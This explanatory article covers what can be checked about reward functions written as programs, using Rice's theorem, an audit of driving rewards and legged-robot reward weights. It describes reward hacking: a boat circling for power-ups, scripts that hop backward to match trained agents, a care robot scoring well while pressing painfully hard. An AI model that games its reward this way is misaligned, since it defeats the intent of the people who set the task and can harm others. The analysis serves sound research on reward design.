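# What can and cannot be checked when a reward function is an ordinary program

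## Why no tool can decide what an arbitrary reward program does

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions in its environment earn high scores. A reward function is the rule that scores each step or outcome of the agent's behaviour. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) set out the usual mathematics in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. At each step t, the agent picks an action in the environment's current state and receives a reward r_t. The return of an episode is the sum of γ^t · r_t over all steps, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and training searches for policies with a high expected return. In their example, a household robot earns 1 point for cleaning the attic, 2 for the bedroom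 and 3 for the kitchen, so cleaning the attic and the kitchen earns 4.

That reward function consists of three numbers. Most are longer, and engineers usually write them in a general-purpose language such as Python. The code can use sensor readings, call a physics simulator or run another program. Mistakes in it matter because training pushes the agent toward whatever earns reward, including behavior the engineers didn't intend. Skalse and colleagues mention a boat-racing game in which the boat spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track.

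An auditor who reads the code before training might ask several questions. Is the reward bounded, or could a single step earn a million points? Does the code ignore a given input, such as the robot's battery level? Does the tidied-up code compute the same thing as last week's version? Can it give the reward for a clean kitchen while the kitchen is dirty? No tool can answer any of these questions correctly for every Python program. This follows from a theorem about programs in general, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. A tool can answer some of the questions for programs written in a narrower language, but some rewards can't be written in such a language.

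### Halting and Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem rests on an older result about whether programs stop. Python is Turing-complete, which means it can express any computation that any computer can perform. For such a language, no algorithm can determine for every program and every input whether the program eventually stops. A yes-or-no question is undecidable when no algorithm answers it correctly for every input.

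Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give the usual proof that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program halts. Suppose such a procedure existed. We could then write a program q that takes a program p as input and uses the procedure to find out whether p halts when given its own text. If p would halt, q loops forever; otherwise, q halts at once. When run on its own text, q would halt exactly if it did not halt, so the procedure cannot exist. Textbooks credit this result to Alan Turing's 1936 paper, but Hamkins and Nenu point out that the word "halt" does not occur there. Turing proved that a closely related problem, whether a program will ever print a given symbol, is undecidable, and Stephen Kleene gave the self-referential argument in 1952.

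Rice (1953) proved what is now called Rice's theorem in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*. In its modern form, the theorem is that every non-trivial semantic property of programs in a Turing-complete language is undecidable. A semantic property depends only on what a program computes, so two programs that give the same outputs for the same inputs share all their semantic properties, however different their code. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

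A two-line reward function is enough to see why. Take any program P and any input x, and write:

```python
def R(s):
    P(x)
    return 2
```

For any program P and input x, we can write a reward function R that runs P on x, discards the result and returns 2, whatever the state s. R returns 2 in every state if P halts on x, and never returns if P runs forever. A tool that could decide whether any reward function written in Python ever returns more than 1 could therefore decide whether P halts on x, for any P and x. No algorithm can do that, so no such tool exists, whether it runs the code or only reads it.

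Small changes to the last line extend the argument to the auditor's questions. If R returns an unlimited quantity, such as distance travelled, then R is unbounded exactly when P halts. If R returns the battery level, the reward depends on the battery exactly when P halts. If last week's version was the single line `return 2`, this week's version is equivalent to it exactly when P halts. Suppose instead that a function returns 1 immediately for a clean kitchen, but runs P on x before returning 1 for a dirty one. It returns 1 for a dirty kitchen exactly when P halts. The general proof follows the same pattern for any non-trivial semantic property. We can assume that a program which never returns anything lacks the property (otherwise we use the opposite property). Because the property is non-trivial, some program b has it. A program that first runs P on x and then runs b on its own input has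 the property exactly when P halts on x.

P can be quite ordinary, although few people would hide an arbitrary program inside a reward. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) comes with a single C program that takes a polynomial with integer coefficients and searches through whole-number values of its variables until the polynomial equals zero. No analyser can decide for every polynomial whether the search ends, because such an analyser would also decide which of these equations have solutions, and mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do that. Some reward code also routinely runs arbitrary programs. For example, a grader, the code that scores a coding model's output, executes whatever the model has just written.

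### Programs that always stop

All of these reductions rely on programs that may run forever, so a natural fix is to ban such programs. One way is to allow only counted loops, whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. *The complexity of loop programs* (Meyer and Ritchie, 1967) studies a language of this kind. Its registers hold whole numbers of any size, and it has five instructions: copy one register to another, add one to a register, set a register to zero, open a loop, and close a loop. The number in a loop's register when the loop starts sets how many times it repeats, even if the register changes later, so every program halts. The language can still multiply, exponentiate and find the x-th prime, and it can compute exactly the primitive recursive functions.

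A language with counted loops can also simulate another program for a limited time, and that is enough to bring the difficulty back:

```python
def R(s, n):
    if halts_within(P, x, n):   # simulate n steps of P on x
        return 2
    return 0
```

This function always terminates, and it returns 2 for some n exactly when P halts on x. Whether the reward ever exceeds 1 is therefore still undecidable, provided that n has no upper limit. Python limits the size of its integers only by the computer's memory. Rice's 1953 paper already extends the theorem, on its last page, to primitive recursive functions, which also always terminate, for properties of the set of values that a function produces.

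The ban makes any question about one particular input decidable, since one can run the code and wait, whereas for Python even "does it return 0 on input 0?" is undecidable. It also lets a tool calculate a limit on running time from the program's text. Meyer and Ritchie define a hierarchy of functions in which each level repeats the one below: f₁(x) is 2x for positive x, f₂(x) is 2^x, f₃(x) is a tower of x twos, and so on. They prove that a program of k instructions, with loops nested at most n deep, takes at most as many steps as the result of applying f_n k times, starting from the largest input. This limit is of little practical use. They remark that if f₇ is the best available bound, the program might as well contain an infinite loop, since for inputs larger than two it would not finish within the lifetime of the Milky Way. They also prove that, for loops nested three or more deep, no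 algorithm can decide whether a program belongs at a lower level than its nesting suggests.

The same question can be decidable for one language and undecidable for another even when neither is Turing-complete. *The Equivalence Problem of Simple Programs* (1970) concerns whether two loop programs compute the same function, as an auditor might ask about a reward program and last week's version of it. The paper gives an algorithm for programs without nested loops, but the question is undecidable when loops are nested two deep. Hunt, Constable and Sahni (1980), in *On the Computational Complexity of Program Scheme Equivalence*, later showed that the un-nested case is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every pair of programs. "Not Turing-complete" is therefore only a rough guide for someone choosing a reward language. One has to ask whether the particular question is decidable for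 that language and how much computation an answer takes.

### Questions about text and questions about finite inputs

Even in Python, a tool can easily answer questions about the text of a reward function. It can count the lines or search for calls to `eval`, the Python function that runs a string as code. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives the example of checking whether the description of a machine has at most 100 states. These checks are useful but limited. Finding a call to `eval` in the text, for example, doesn't show whether the program ever reaches that call, which is undecidable in general.

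Rice's theorem does not cover questions about how a program runs, and some of these are decidable while others are not. Whether a program runs for at least seven steps on the input 1776 is decidable, as *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* notes, because one can run it and count. Whether a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, ever writes a 0 on its tape for some input is undecidable, according to Grinnell College's *Rice's Theorem*.

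Unlike the idealized machines discussed so far, real computers have finite memory and take inputs of a fixed size. This makes many semantic questions decidable in principle, but trying every input is still hopeless. A reward function that always halts and reads ten 64-bit numbers has 2^640 possible inputs, or about 4.6 × 10^192. A machine testing 10^18 inputs a second since the Big Bang would have covered only about 4 × 10^35 of them. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, make the same count for a neural network with L bits of input and call the result "decidable, though untractable". They consider a finite limit useful only if it is manageable, on the order of 2^80 rather than 2^1,000,000.

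If a reward program has few enough possible inputs, we can test them all. A reward that reads three yes-or-no flags has eight, and testing all eight amounts to a proof. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* makes this point about its title, a maxim from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra.

An earlier version of *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo and colleagues, 2025) claims that a guarantee of halting makes other non-trivial properties decidable too. The function R(s, n) above is a counterexample, because it always halts but the question about it is still undecidable. The argument in Melo and colleagues' neural-network example needs a fixed input length as well as halting.

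Gumbau Mezquita also criticises this proposal, arguing that properties of a single finite system are decidable, though usually intractable to check, but that whether a property holds for finite systems of every size is again undecidable in general. The argument relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 proof that no algorithm can list exactly those statements of first-order logic that hold in every finite structure. For example, an auditor can check a cleaning reward for a three-room house by brute force, but checking it for houses with any number of rooms reintroduces an unbounded n. Gumbau Mezquita then draws a much broader conclusion, that no algorithm can certify that a general, self-modifying AI system will stay safe. That argument depends on a system that keeps changing, whereas a team can freeze a reward file and fix the number of rooms.

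The table puts the results together. Its last column assumes code that always halts.

| Question about the reward code | Python, unlimited memory | Counted loops, numbers of any size | Ten 64-bit inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the text contain a call to `eval`? | decidable | decidable | decidable |
| Is the reward 0 on this one input? | undecidable | decidable by running it | decidable by running it |
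| Does the reward ever exceed 1? | undecidable | undecidable | decidable, with up to 2^640 runs |
| Does it compute the same function as last week's version? | undecidable | decidable without nested loops, undecidable with them | decidable, with up to 2^640 runs of each version |

"Undecidable" in this table means that no single algorithm works for every program. It may still be possible to verify a particular reward function. After stating that no general method exists, Rice adds, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) draws the same distinction. Meyer and Ritchie give compilers as an example. No algorithm can find every possible improvement to a program, but people still write compilers that improve most of the programs they compile.

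A programmer can also write code that makes a property obvious. If the last line of a reward function is `return max(-1, min(1, score(s)))`, the reward lies between −1 and 1 as long as `score` returns a number, however `score` works. Melo and colleagues recommend this approach for AI systems in general, building the guarantee into the design rather than trying to establish it afterwards for an arbitrary system. Their simplest case is a function that clips a network's output to the range of a probability. In the general version, a filter replaces any output that a "judge" program rejects, and they concede that the main difficulty is writing the judge. The clipped reward has the same weakness, because `score` may still count the wrong thing even though the reward is bounded.

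### What the code computes and what the agent will do

The questions so far concern what reward code computes. The auditor presumably cares more about how an agent will behave after training on it, which is hard to predict even when the code is very simple.

Suppose that the household robot's owner values all three rooms equally, at 1 point each, but the reward function gives 1 point for cleaning the attic and nothing for the other rooms. Cleaning only the attic then earns 1 and cleaning only the other two rooms earns 0, although the owner would prefer to have the two rooms cleaned. Skalse and colleagues call such a pair of reward functions hackable, meaning that there are two policies π and π′ such that π′ has the higher expected return under one function and π has the higher expected return under the other. A reward function that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing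 for the kitchen is not hackable in this example, even though it leaves out a room.

Now suppose the reward gives 1 point for every room, while the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner. The reward and the owner's values are then an unhackable pair. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the pair becomes hackable, because the attic and bedroom together score more points than the kitchen alone (2 against 1) but are worth less to the owner (2.5 against 3). Only the owner's values differ between the two cases, so no analysis of the reward code could detect the difference.

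When policies may choose their actions at random, reward functions are usually hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove this for any set of policies that contains an open set (roughly, a set with room for small changes to the action probabilities in every direction). On such a set, two non-trivial reward functions, meaning ones that don't give every policy the same return, are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically. For a finite set of policies, there is always a non-trivial reward function that is unhackable with respect to the true one without being equivalent to it, provided the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state), taken as points in space, don't all lie on one line. Skalse and colleagues originally required only that at least two policies have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added the condition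 about the line, which is necessary because, with just two policies, any reward function that gives them different returns either agrees with the true ranking or reverses it.

These theorems show what could go wrong but don't predict what will. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" because it also counts harmless cases in which a policy with a low written reward would have been very good. For example, a policy that solves climate change might score low on a dishwashing reward, but an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find it. They add that hackability by no means guarantees hacking. Predicting what will go wrong requires a model of the environment and of the learning algorithm, and the text of the reward function contains neither. A policy's expected return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward times the discounted visit count, and the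 visit counts depend on how the environment responds to the agent.

The auditor's question about the dirty kitchen has two parts. The first is whether some input makes the code give a reward while the kitchen is dirty. The second is whether the robot can bring that input about, perhaps by covering its own camera, which depends on the robot and the house. For a small environment with known rules, a computer can work out the answer to the second part. If the environment is a simulator in a general-purpose language, this part is also undecidable, because a simulated door might open only after P halts on x, and deciding whether the robot can get into the kitchen would then require solving the halting problem.

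### Restricting the language, accepting false alarms, demanding a proof

Even for the code alone, a team that wants assurance has to give something up, and there are broadly three ways to do it. One is to restrict the language until the question the team cares about can be decided with a practical amount of computation. Reward machines do this for reinforcement learning: they are finite-state machines that read events from the environment and output rewards. Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what, is narrow enough that a tool can translate its rules into formulas for an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers, strings and similar data can be satisfied. People whose rules don't fit the restricted language will want an escape hatch, a feature that lets it call arbitrary code, which its checker cannot analyze.

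Another option is to keep the general-purpose language and accept that the tool will make mistakes. Static analysis, which works out facts about a program from its text without running it, always involves some compromise of this kind. The Grinnell notes give the example of the Java compiler, which rejects code that might read a variable before the variable has a value. In their example, a method sets x to 5 only if a function called `alwaysTrue` returns true, and then prints x. The function always returns true, so x always has a value when it is printed, but the compiler still rejects the method. This is a false alarm, a warning about a fault that the program does not have. In exchange, the check is sound, meaning that it never declares a program free of a fault that the program has. Abstract interpretation, the theory behind many sound analysers, provides this guarantee by computing with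 rough descriptions of values, such as ranges, instead of the values themselves. Many practical tools give up soundness to reduce false alarms. *Static Code Analysis with CodeChecker* (2024) observes that developers stop taking an everyday bug-finding tool seriously unless it has few false alarms, and that such a tool will miss some real errors. For reward code, the better choice presumably depends on how much harm a missed fault would do and whether anyone reads the warnings.

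The remaining option is to require a proof with each program. Finding a proof may be arbitrarily hard, but checking one is mechanical and always ends, so the checker never has to decide an undecidable question. The program's author must supply the proof, and the checker will reject a correct program that arrives without one. The author also needs a specification, a precise statement of what the program is required to do, and for "the kitchen is clean" that may be harder to write than the reward function. In the lecture *On the reliability of programs*, Dijkstra argued for proofs because he considered debugging an inadequate way to make programs correct, and added that programmers must tailor their programs to the requirements of the proof. In practice, requiring proofs is close to restricting the language, since authors will avoid whatever they cannot prove anything about.

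## An audit by hand of published driving rewards

Many of the rewards that researchers wrote for self-driving cars in the late 2010s are short enough to check by hand. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, did this for 19 papers published between 2017 and 2020. Thirteen were all the papers they could find on reinforcement learning for driving at leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and six came from respected venues more focused on driving. They picked ten of the 19 arbitrarily for close study and wrote to the authors for missing details. Their findings describe the rewards of that period, and some newer driving rewards are neural networks that nobody could audit in this way.

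### Eight checks

According to Knox and colleagues, a reward that fails any of the first four checks in the table is faulty, while failing one of the last four is a warning.

| Check | What counts as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward includes hints about how to drive, with no assurance that they do no harm | 13 of 19 papers used such hints |
| Preference order | The reward ranks two drives the opposite way from everyone concerned | 7 of 9 rewards |
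| Risk tolerance | The reward favors driving at a crash rate that people would not accept | 9 of 9 rewards |
| Learnable loopholes | Trained agents earn reward through unwanted behavior | no catastrophic case, one mild one |
| Missing attributes | The reward ignores an outcome that people care about | no count |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | no count |
| Trial-and-error design | The designers tuned the reward until the agent performed well | all 8 teams that described their process |
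| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the problem, such as the discount factor | 9 of 10 papers |

Reward shaping means adding rewards for behavior that usually goes with success, in the hope that the agent will learn faster. The papers rewarded cars for staying near the center of the lane, for steering straight and for overtaking. One penalized lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Some methods, such as potential-based shaping, provably leave the best policies unchanged, but none of the eight papers in the close study that used shaping discussed such a guarantee. Only one mentioned a drawback, which was that its racing car did not find the best line because it was rewarded for staying in the middle of the track. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still lists heading alignment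 and smooth steering among the commonly used rewards.

### Crashing halfway or staying parked

To check preference order, the auditors compared the return from driving well until a crash halfway to the destination with the return from never leaving the parking place. They could estimate both returns for nine of the ten rewards (a collision appears to be impossible in the tenth paper's task). The crash has the higher return under seven of the nine.

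One of these seven rewards comes from the paper that introduced CARLA, a driving simulator. It gives 1 point per meter of progress and subtracts at most 0.00002 points for collision damage. On a 1 km route, the crashing car earns about 501 points and the parked car earns none, so the damage term would have to be about 25 million times larger to reverse the order. In another paper's highway reward, a crash subtracts 10 points, but driving at 80 km/h earns 1 point per time step. If the simulator runs at 30 steps a second, as the auditors assumed, a third of a second at that speed is enough to offset the crash penalty. One of the seven rewards comes from a racing video game, and the auditors add that real-world safety standards don't apply to it.

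### How many kilometers per collision

The other two rewards rank the successful trip highest, the parked car second and the crash lowest. A reward with this correct order can still favor very dangerous driving over parking, so the auditors also calculated how often a car could crash before parking would score higher than driving.

Suppose that a trip succeeds with probability p and otherwise ends in a crash halfway. Driving and parking have the same expected return G when

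G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash),

which gives

p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash)).

At this indifference point there are p/(1 − p) successful trips for every crash, and the trip that ends in the crash adds half a route. Therefore

km per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × route length.

On a 10 km route with 1 point per kilometer and a collision penalty of 10, a successful trip returns 10, a crash halfway returns 5 − 10 = −5, and parking returns 0. Driving and parking earn the same on average when the probability of a successful trip is p = 5/15 = 1/3, and the formula then gives (0.5 + 0.5) × 10 = 10 km per collision. A car that crashes slightly less often than once every 10 km therefore earns more on average than a parked one.

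With a reward of 1 point per kilometer, the car breaks even when the points it earns between two crashes equal the penalty for a crash. The break-even distance between crashes, in kilometers, therefore equals the penalty, provided that the penalty is large enough to rank a crash below parking. A designer who will tolerate only one collision per million kilometers needs a penalty of 1,000,000.

Under the two rewards that passed the previous check, driving and parking score equally when the car averages 1.02 km and 0.11 km per collision, respectively. For comparison, the auditors estimated the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying the age group's rate by 37. A car that averages 1.02 km per collision would crash about 2,000 times as often as these drivers. The other seven rewards rank even a certain crash above parking, so all nine can favor driving over parking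 for a car that crashes more often than these drivers.

A very large crash penalty could prevent learning. A beginner crashes often, so leaving the car parked would score better than driving, and the algorithm would learn to park. Knox and colleagues reply that designers could start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or phase the penalty in. The true reward would keep the full penalty throughout, while the training reward would start with a small one and raise it to the true value as the driving improved. Because this shaping would be temporary, it could not change which policies are best in the end. They also point out that a penalty lenient enough to keep a beginner driving soon becomes too lenient as the driving improves. They did not test this scheme, and they left it to future work to show that agents can learn from rewards that pass the checks.

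Clipping, in which training software limits every reward to a fixed range, can also shrink a large penalty. Knox's lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* list this as a trap, with the example of −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for arrival. If the software clips rewards to between −1 and 1, the collision subtracts only 1 point. In the 10 km example, the halfway crash would then return 5 − 1 = 4 and again rank above parking.

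### What the papers left out

Pencil and paper were enough because most of the ten rewards are sums of three to five terms with fixed weights. The auditors calculated the number of steps from the route length, the speed and the duration of a step. They multiplied it by the reward per step, then added any penalty or bonus at the end. This meant they did not have to simulate a drive step by step.

However, only one of the ten papers fully described the reward function, the discount factor, the conditions that end an episode and the length of a time step. The auditors got the missing details from the authors where they could. The first author of the highway paper did not know how long a step lasted in simulated time and no longer had access to the route length, so the auditors assumed 30 steps a second and a 1 km route. They also assumed that the car drives well until it crashes and collects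 the highest plausible value of each positive term, which raises the return of the crashing drive too. They list their assumptions and expect other choices would not change the overall result. With margins as wide as 501 points to 0, that seems right for most of the rewards.

The auditors also ignored discounting, reasoning that it is usually part of the learning method and not of a task with a definite end. Nearly all the papers' agents were trained with discounting, however. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ten steps a second, a collision 30 seconds away counts for only about 5% of its penalty, so including discounting would generally make the penalty for a distant crash even smaller.

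Calculating by hand can introduce errors. For the reward that came out at 1.02 km, the appendix gives the return of the crashing drive as −515.71, which is the formula's value for a collision at zero speed. At the speed the auditors assumed, the return is about −2,342. Their final figure is consistent with this value, so the error did not affect the result, but a short script would have avoided it.

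### What a tool could take over

A tool could run some of the checks on a closed-form reward, meaning a formula with fixed weights over named quantities. It could calculate the returns of the three drives and solve for p. It could also use an SMT solver to search realistic ranges of speed and route length for values that rank the crash above parking. It could look for missing attributes by comparing the quantities in the formula with a list that a person supplies, and it could reject a submission that lacks a discount factor or a time step.

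If a reward function is arbitrary code, a tool can still run it on one recorded drive and report the return, provided the code halts. The tool cannot decide in general whether some crash scores higher than parking, or whether the reward depends on passenger comfort at all. Two of the ten rewards already have this problem because their formulas, though short, take inputs from other programs. One takes its values from a motion planner. The other takes the ideal path from the simulator's programming interface and uses a target speed that depends on traffic lights and obstacles. Knox and colleagues worked around this by assuming convenient values, for example that the car always drives at the target speed.

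Other checks need information that is not in the reward. One paper's reward includes a bonus for driving in the right-hand lane when it is free. This is a legal duty in some US states but only a hint about how to drive in others, so whether the bonus counts as shaping depends on where the car is. A collision penalty and a penalty for repair costs both penalize the same dented bumper, even if they share no variables. Whether a reward has loopholes also depends on the environment, and only the designers know how they arrived at the weights.

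In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner found no comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards other than these manual checks. They consider the checks hard to carry out, and say that checking by hand whether a reward encourages unwanted behavior is impractical in a domain as complex as driving. They suggest that an automatic framework could start from existing programs that generate dangerous traffic scenarios. Most of the papers they reviewed added up the reward terms, with or without weights. One alternative they describe is to rank the objectives strictly, so that no amount of progress can make up for a breach of safety. This removes the need for a penalty of a million, but somebody has to tune a threshold for each objective by hand.

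### Tuning by trial and error

Eight teams told the auditors how they had designed their rewards, and all eight described the same procedure. They wrote a weighted sum, trained an agent, looked at its behavior, changed the weights or the terms, and repeated. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that this was normal outside driving too. Of the 24 practitioners they surveyed, 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

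The reward may end up suited to one learning algorithm and its settings. To measure this, Booth and colleagues used a small grid world in which an agent should spend as little time hungry as possible but can eat only when it is not thirsty. Each reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They trained agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did at the actual task. When they changed only the discount factor or the learning rate, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one, with rank correlations between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation.

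They then gave 30 people with reinforcement-learning experience, mostly graduate students, an hour to design a reward for this task. In 53% of cases, the best policy under the submitted reward failed at the task in at least some layouts of the grid. Most participants (83%) had judged how good each state was without considering how the rewards would add up. One gave 0.3 points for every step spent hungry but not thirsty, and the best policy under that reward is to stay at the water and drink forever.

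People made mistakes even when the reward was a table of four numbers, which is about as easy to analyze as a reward can be. Booth and colleagues could detect the errors mechanically because they had a small grid, known rules, and a correct measure of success to compare with, none of which is available for driving.

### Measuring agreement with people

Several earlier metrics for rewards also need a correct reward for comparison. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose one that needs only human judgments, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person says which of two drives is better, for many pairs, and the reward's expected returns rank the same pairs. If P is the number of pairs on which the rankings agree and Q the number on which they disagree, the coefficient is

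(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)),

where X and Y count the pairs that are tied only under the reward or only for the person. It runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

In their driving example, a successful trip returns 10, parking 0 and a crash −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above parking. A sensible person would rather park than accept one crash in ten trips. The four options form six pairs, and the reward's ranking disagrees with the person's on one of them, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Including gambles among the options adds the risk check to the metric. But the metric counts all disagreements equally, so a reward that ranked parking above a successful trip and got everything else right would also score 0.67, although its fault is excessive caution.

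Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested whether the score helps people tune weights. Eleven practitioners adjusted the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Six of them saw the score, and agents trained on their rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. With groups this small, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Those who saw the score still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, and the researchers then trained reward models directly on human preferences.

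Some driving researchers also use learned rewards. *DriveReward* (2026) presents a vision-language model, a neural network that processes images and text. Its predicted driving scores serve as the reward or supplement a rule-based one. An auditor cannot read a collision penalty off such a network, but can still compare its scores for recordings of a crash and of a parked car. The result holds only for those recordings.

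Elsewhere, language models now do much of the trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a model writes rewards in Python, software trains agents on them, and the model revises the code based on the results. Most of these rewards are still weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights. The researchers also checked the rewards that came with the robot benchmarks they used. In a simulated care task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch even though it at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. For a humanoid robot's walking and crawling tasks, the researchers wrote simple scripts that hopped backward or rocked in place and earned about as much reward as the best trained agents.

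## Walking robots: a table of weights over arbitrary code

Engineers who train walking robots use weighted sums much like the driving rewards, but their software gives the sum a fixed layout. A configuration file lists named terms, each with a weight, and each name refers to a Python function. Three frameworks that work this way are legged_gym, which ETH Zurich's Robotic Systems Lab built on NVIDIA's Isaac Gym simulator, Isaac Lab, which uses NVIDIA's Isaac Sim, and mjlab, which uses the MuJoCo physics simulator. Stripped of bookkeeping, the code that computes the reward at each step looks like this:

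```python
total = 0
for name, weight in weights.items():
    total += weight * dt * terms[name](env)
```

Here `dt` is the length of a step in seconds, often 0.02, and `env` is the simulated environment. mjlab's *Rewards* explains that multiplying by the step length keeps an episode's total the same whether the controller runs at 50 or 200 steps a second. A weight can therefore be read as points per second. The multiplication is on by default, but mjlab users can switch it off.

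The weights below come from an example configuration in Context7's *Isaac Gym Environments for Legged Robots*, which summarizes the legged_gym repository. The formulas come from equivalent terms in LeggedGym-Ex's *Developing Custom Reward Functions*, the guide to a separate framework in the same style, and in Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards*.

| Term | Weight | What the function returns |
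|---|---|---|
| Velocity tracking | 1.0 | exp(−e²/0.25), where e is the gap in m/s between the commanded and actual horizontal velocity |
| Turning | 0.5 | the same formula for the turning rate in rad/s |
| Vertical velocity | −2.0 | the square of the body's vertical velocity |
| Collision | −1.0 | the number of thighs and shanks that are touching something |
| Torque | −0.00001 | the sum of the squared torques at the joints |

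The first two terms reward the robot for following commands. The others discourage bouncing, walking on its knees and wasting energy. The example configuration has five more terms, one of them with a weight of zero.

Projects copy weights from one another. MotrixLab's *Unitree GO1 Locomotion* lists the same tracking, turning, vertical velocity and torque weights for a different robot. The company Menlo says in *reinforcement learning reward design* that open-source work heavily influenced the rewards for its Asimov humanoid.

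### Bounds from the table

Some facts about the reward follow from the table and the range of each term, without any simulation. An exponential of a negative number never exceeds 1, so the five terms can add up to at most 1.5 points per second. That is 0.03 points per step, or 30 points in a 20-second episode.

The lower bound is harder to find. On a four-legged robot, the collision term can't go below −8 points per second, because there are four thighs and four shanks. If the robot has 12 joints and its motors are limited to 40 newton-meters each, the torque term can't go below about −0.19 points per second. The formula doesn't limit vertical velocity, so the only guaranteed limit may be the simulator's own. LeggedGym-Ex's *legged_robot_config.py* sets that limit to 1,000 m/s by default, and at that speed the term would subtract two million points per second. A person who knows that the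 robot rarely moves vertically faster than 1 m/s would put the realistic penalty at 2 points per second, and could then conclude that bouncing and collisions can each cancel out the reward for perfect tracking, while torque can't.

The weights need this wide a range because they multiply quantities in different units. The weight on vertical velocity is 200,000 times the weight on torque, but the first multiplies the square of a velocity in meters per second and the second multiplies squared torques in newton-meters. One shank on the ground subtracts 1 point per second, the same as a vertical velocity of 0.71 m/s or a torque of 91 newton-meters at every one of the 12 joints. These equivalences are not apparent from the weights −1.0, −2.0 and −0.00001 alone. The balance between the penalties also changes with the robot, because a heavier robot needs larger torques to stand up, and doubling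 every torque quadruples the torque penalty.

A reader can also calculate the reward a robot earns for doing nothing. Suppose the command is to walk straight ahead at 0.5 m/s and the robot stands still. It earns exp(−0.25/0.25), or 0.37, for velocity tracking, and the full 0.5 for turning, because the command was not to turn. The total is 58% of the maximum, minus a small penalty for the torque needed to stand. With a command of 1 m/s, it would be 35%. Walking well still earns more, but an agent that can't yet walk well could lose some of this reward by trying.

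### When falling pays

Training software usually ends an episode when the robot falls. If an unskilled robot collects more penalties than rewards, falling lets it avoid the remaining penalties, so designers add a penalty for falling. Modulabs' *H1 RewardsCfg 설정* reproduces Isaac Lab's configuration for Unitree's H1 humanoid robot, in which this penalty has a weight of −200. That looks prohibitive next to the weights of 1.0 for following commands.

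However, the function behind it returns 1 only on the step in which the robot falls, and Isaac Lab's *omni.isaac.lab.managers* confirms that the software multiplies every weight by the step length. With a step of 0.02 seconds, a fall costs 200 × 0.02 = 4 points. Suppose that a clumsy gait costs a net 1 point per second and the episode has 20 seconds left. Carrying on then returns −20 and falling immediately returns −4, so falling is better. In general, falling pays if

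c · T > |w| · dt,

where c is the net cost of the gait per second, T the remaining time in seconds and w the weight of the fall penalty. In this example, the weight would have to be below −1,000 to make carrying on the better choice for the whole 20 seconds.

A training log in Arm's *Train a Humanoid Locomotion Policy with Isaac Lab on DGX Spark* shows that these numbers are realistic. At iteration 15, every H1 episode ended in a fall, and the fall penalty appears in the log as −0.2000. The other totals imply that each logged value is a sum divided by an episode length of 20 seconds, so the penalty was −4 points, as calculated. The remaining terms totaled about −1.3 points over an average episode of 1.2 seconds, or −1.1 points per second.

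But the H1 did learn to walk. One reason may be the discount factor, which Arm gives as 0.99 per step. At 50 steps a second, 20 seconds at −1 point per second then add up to

−0.02 · (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁹⁹⁹) ≈ −2.

Falling at once still loses 4 points, so it is no longer better than walking unless the gait loses more than 2 points per second. This reversal comes from the discount factor, which is set in the learning algorithm rather than in the reward table. The rewards for following commands presumably helped too, since walking earns a positive total once the gait is good enough.

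Time scaling also shrinks penalties for single events. At 200 steps a second, the same weight of −200 subtracts only 1 point for a fall. The claim that totals don't depend on the simulation frequency is right for terms that accumulate over time, such as velocity tracking, but wrong for terms that are nonzero on a single step and for the penalty on changes between successive actions. If the controller makes the same smooth movement in four times as many steps, each change is a quarter as large and its square a sixteenth. A tool could warn about both cases if each term were labeled as measuring a rate, an event or a change between steps, but none of the three frameworks requires such a label.

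### One line outside the table

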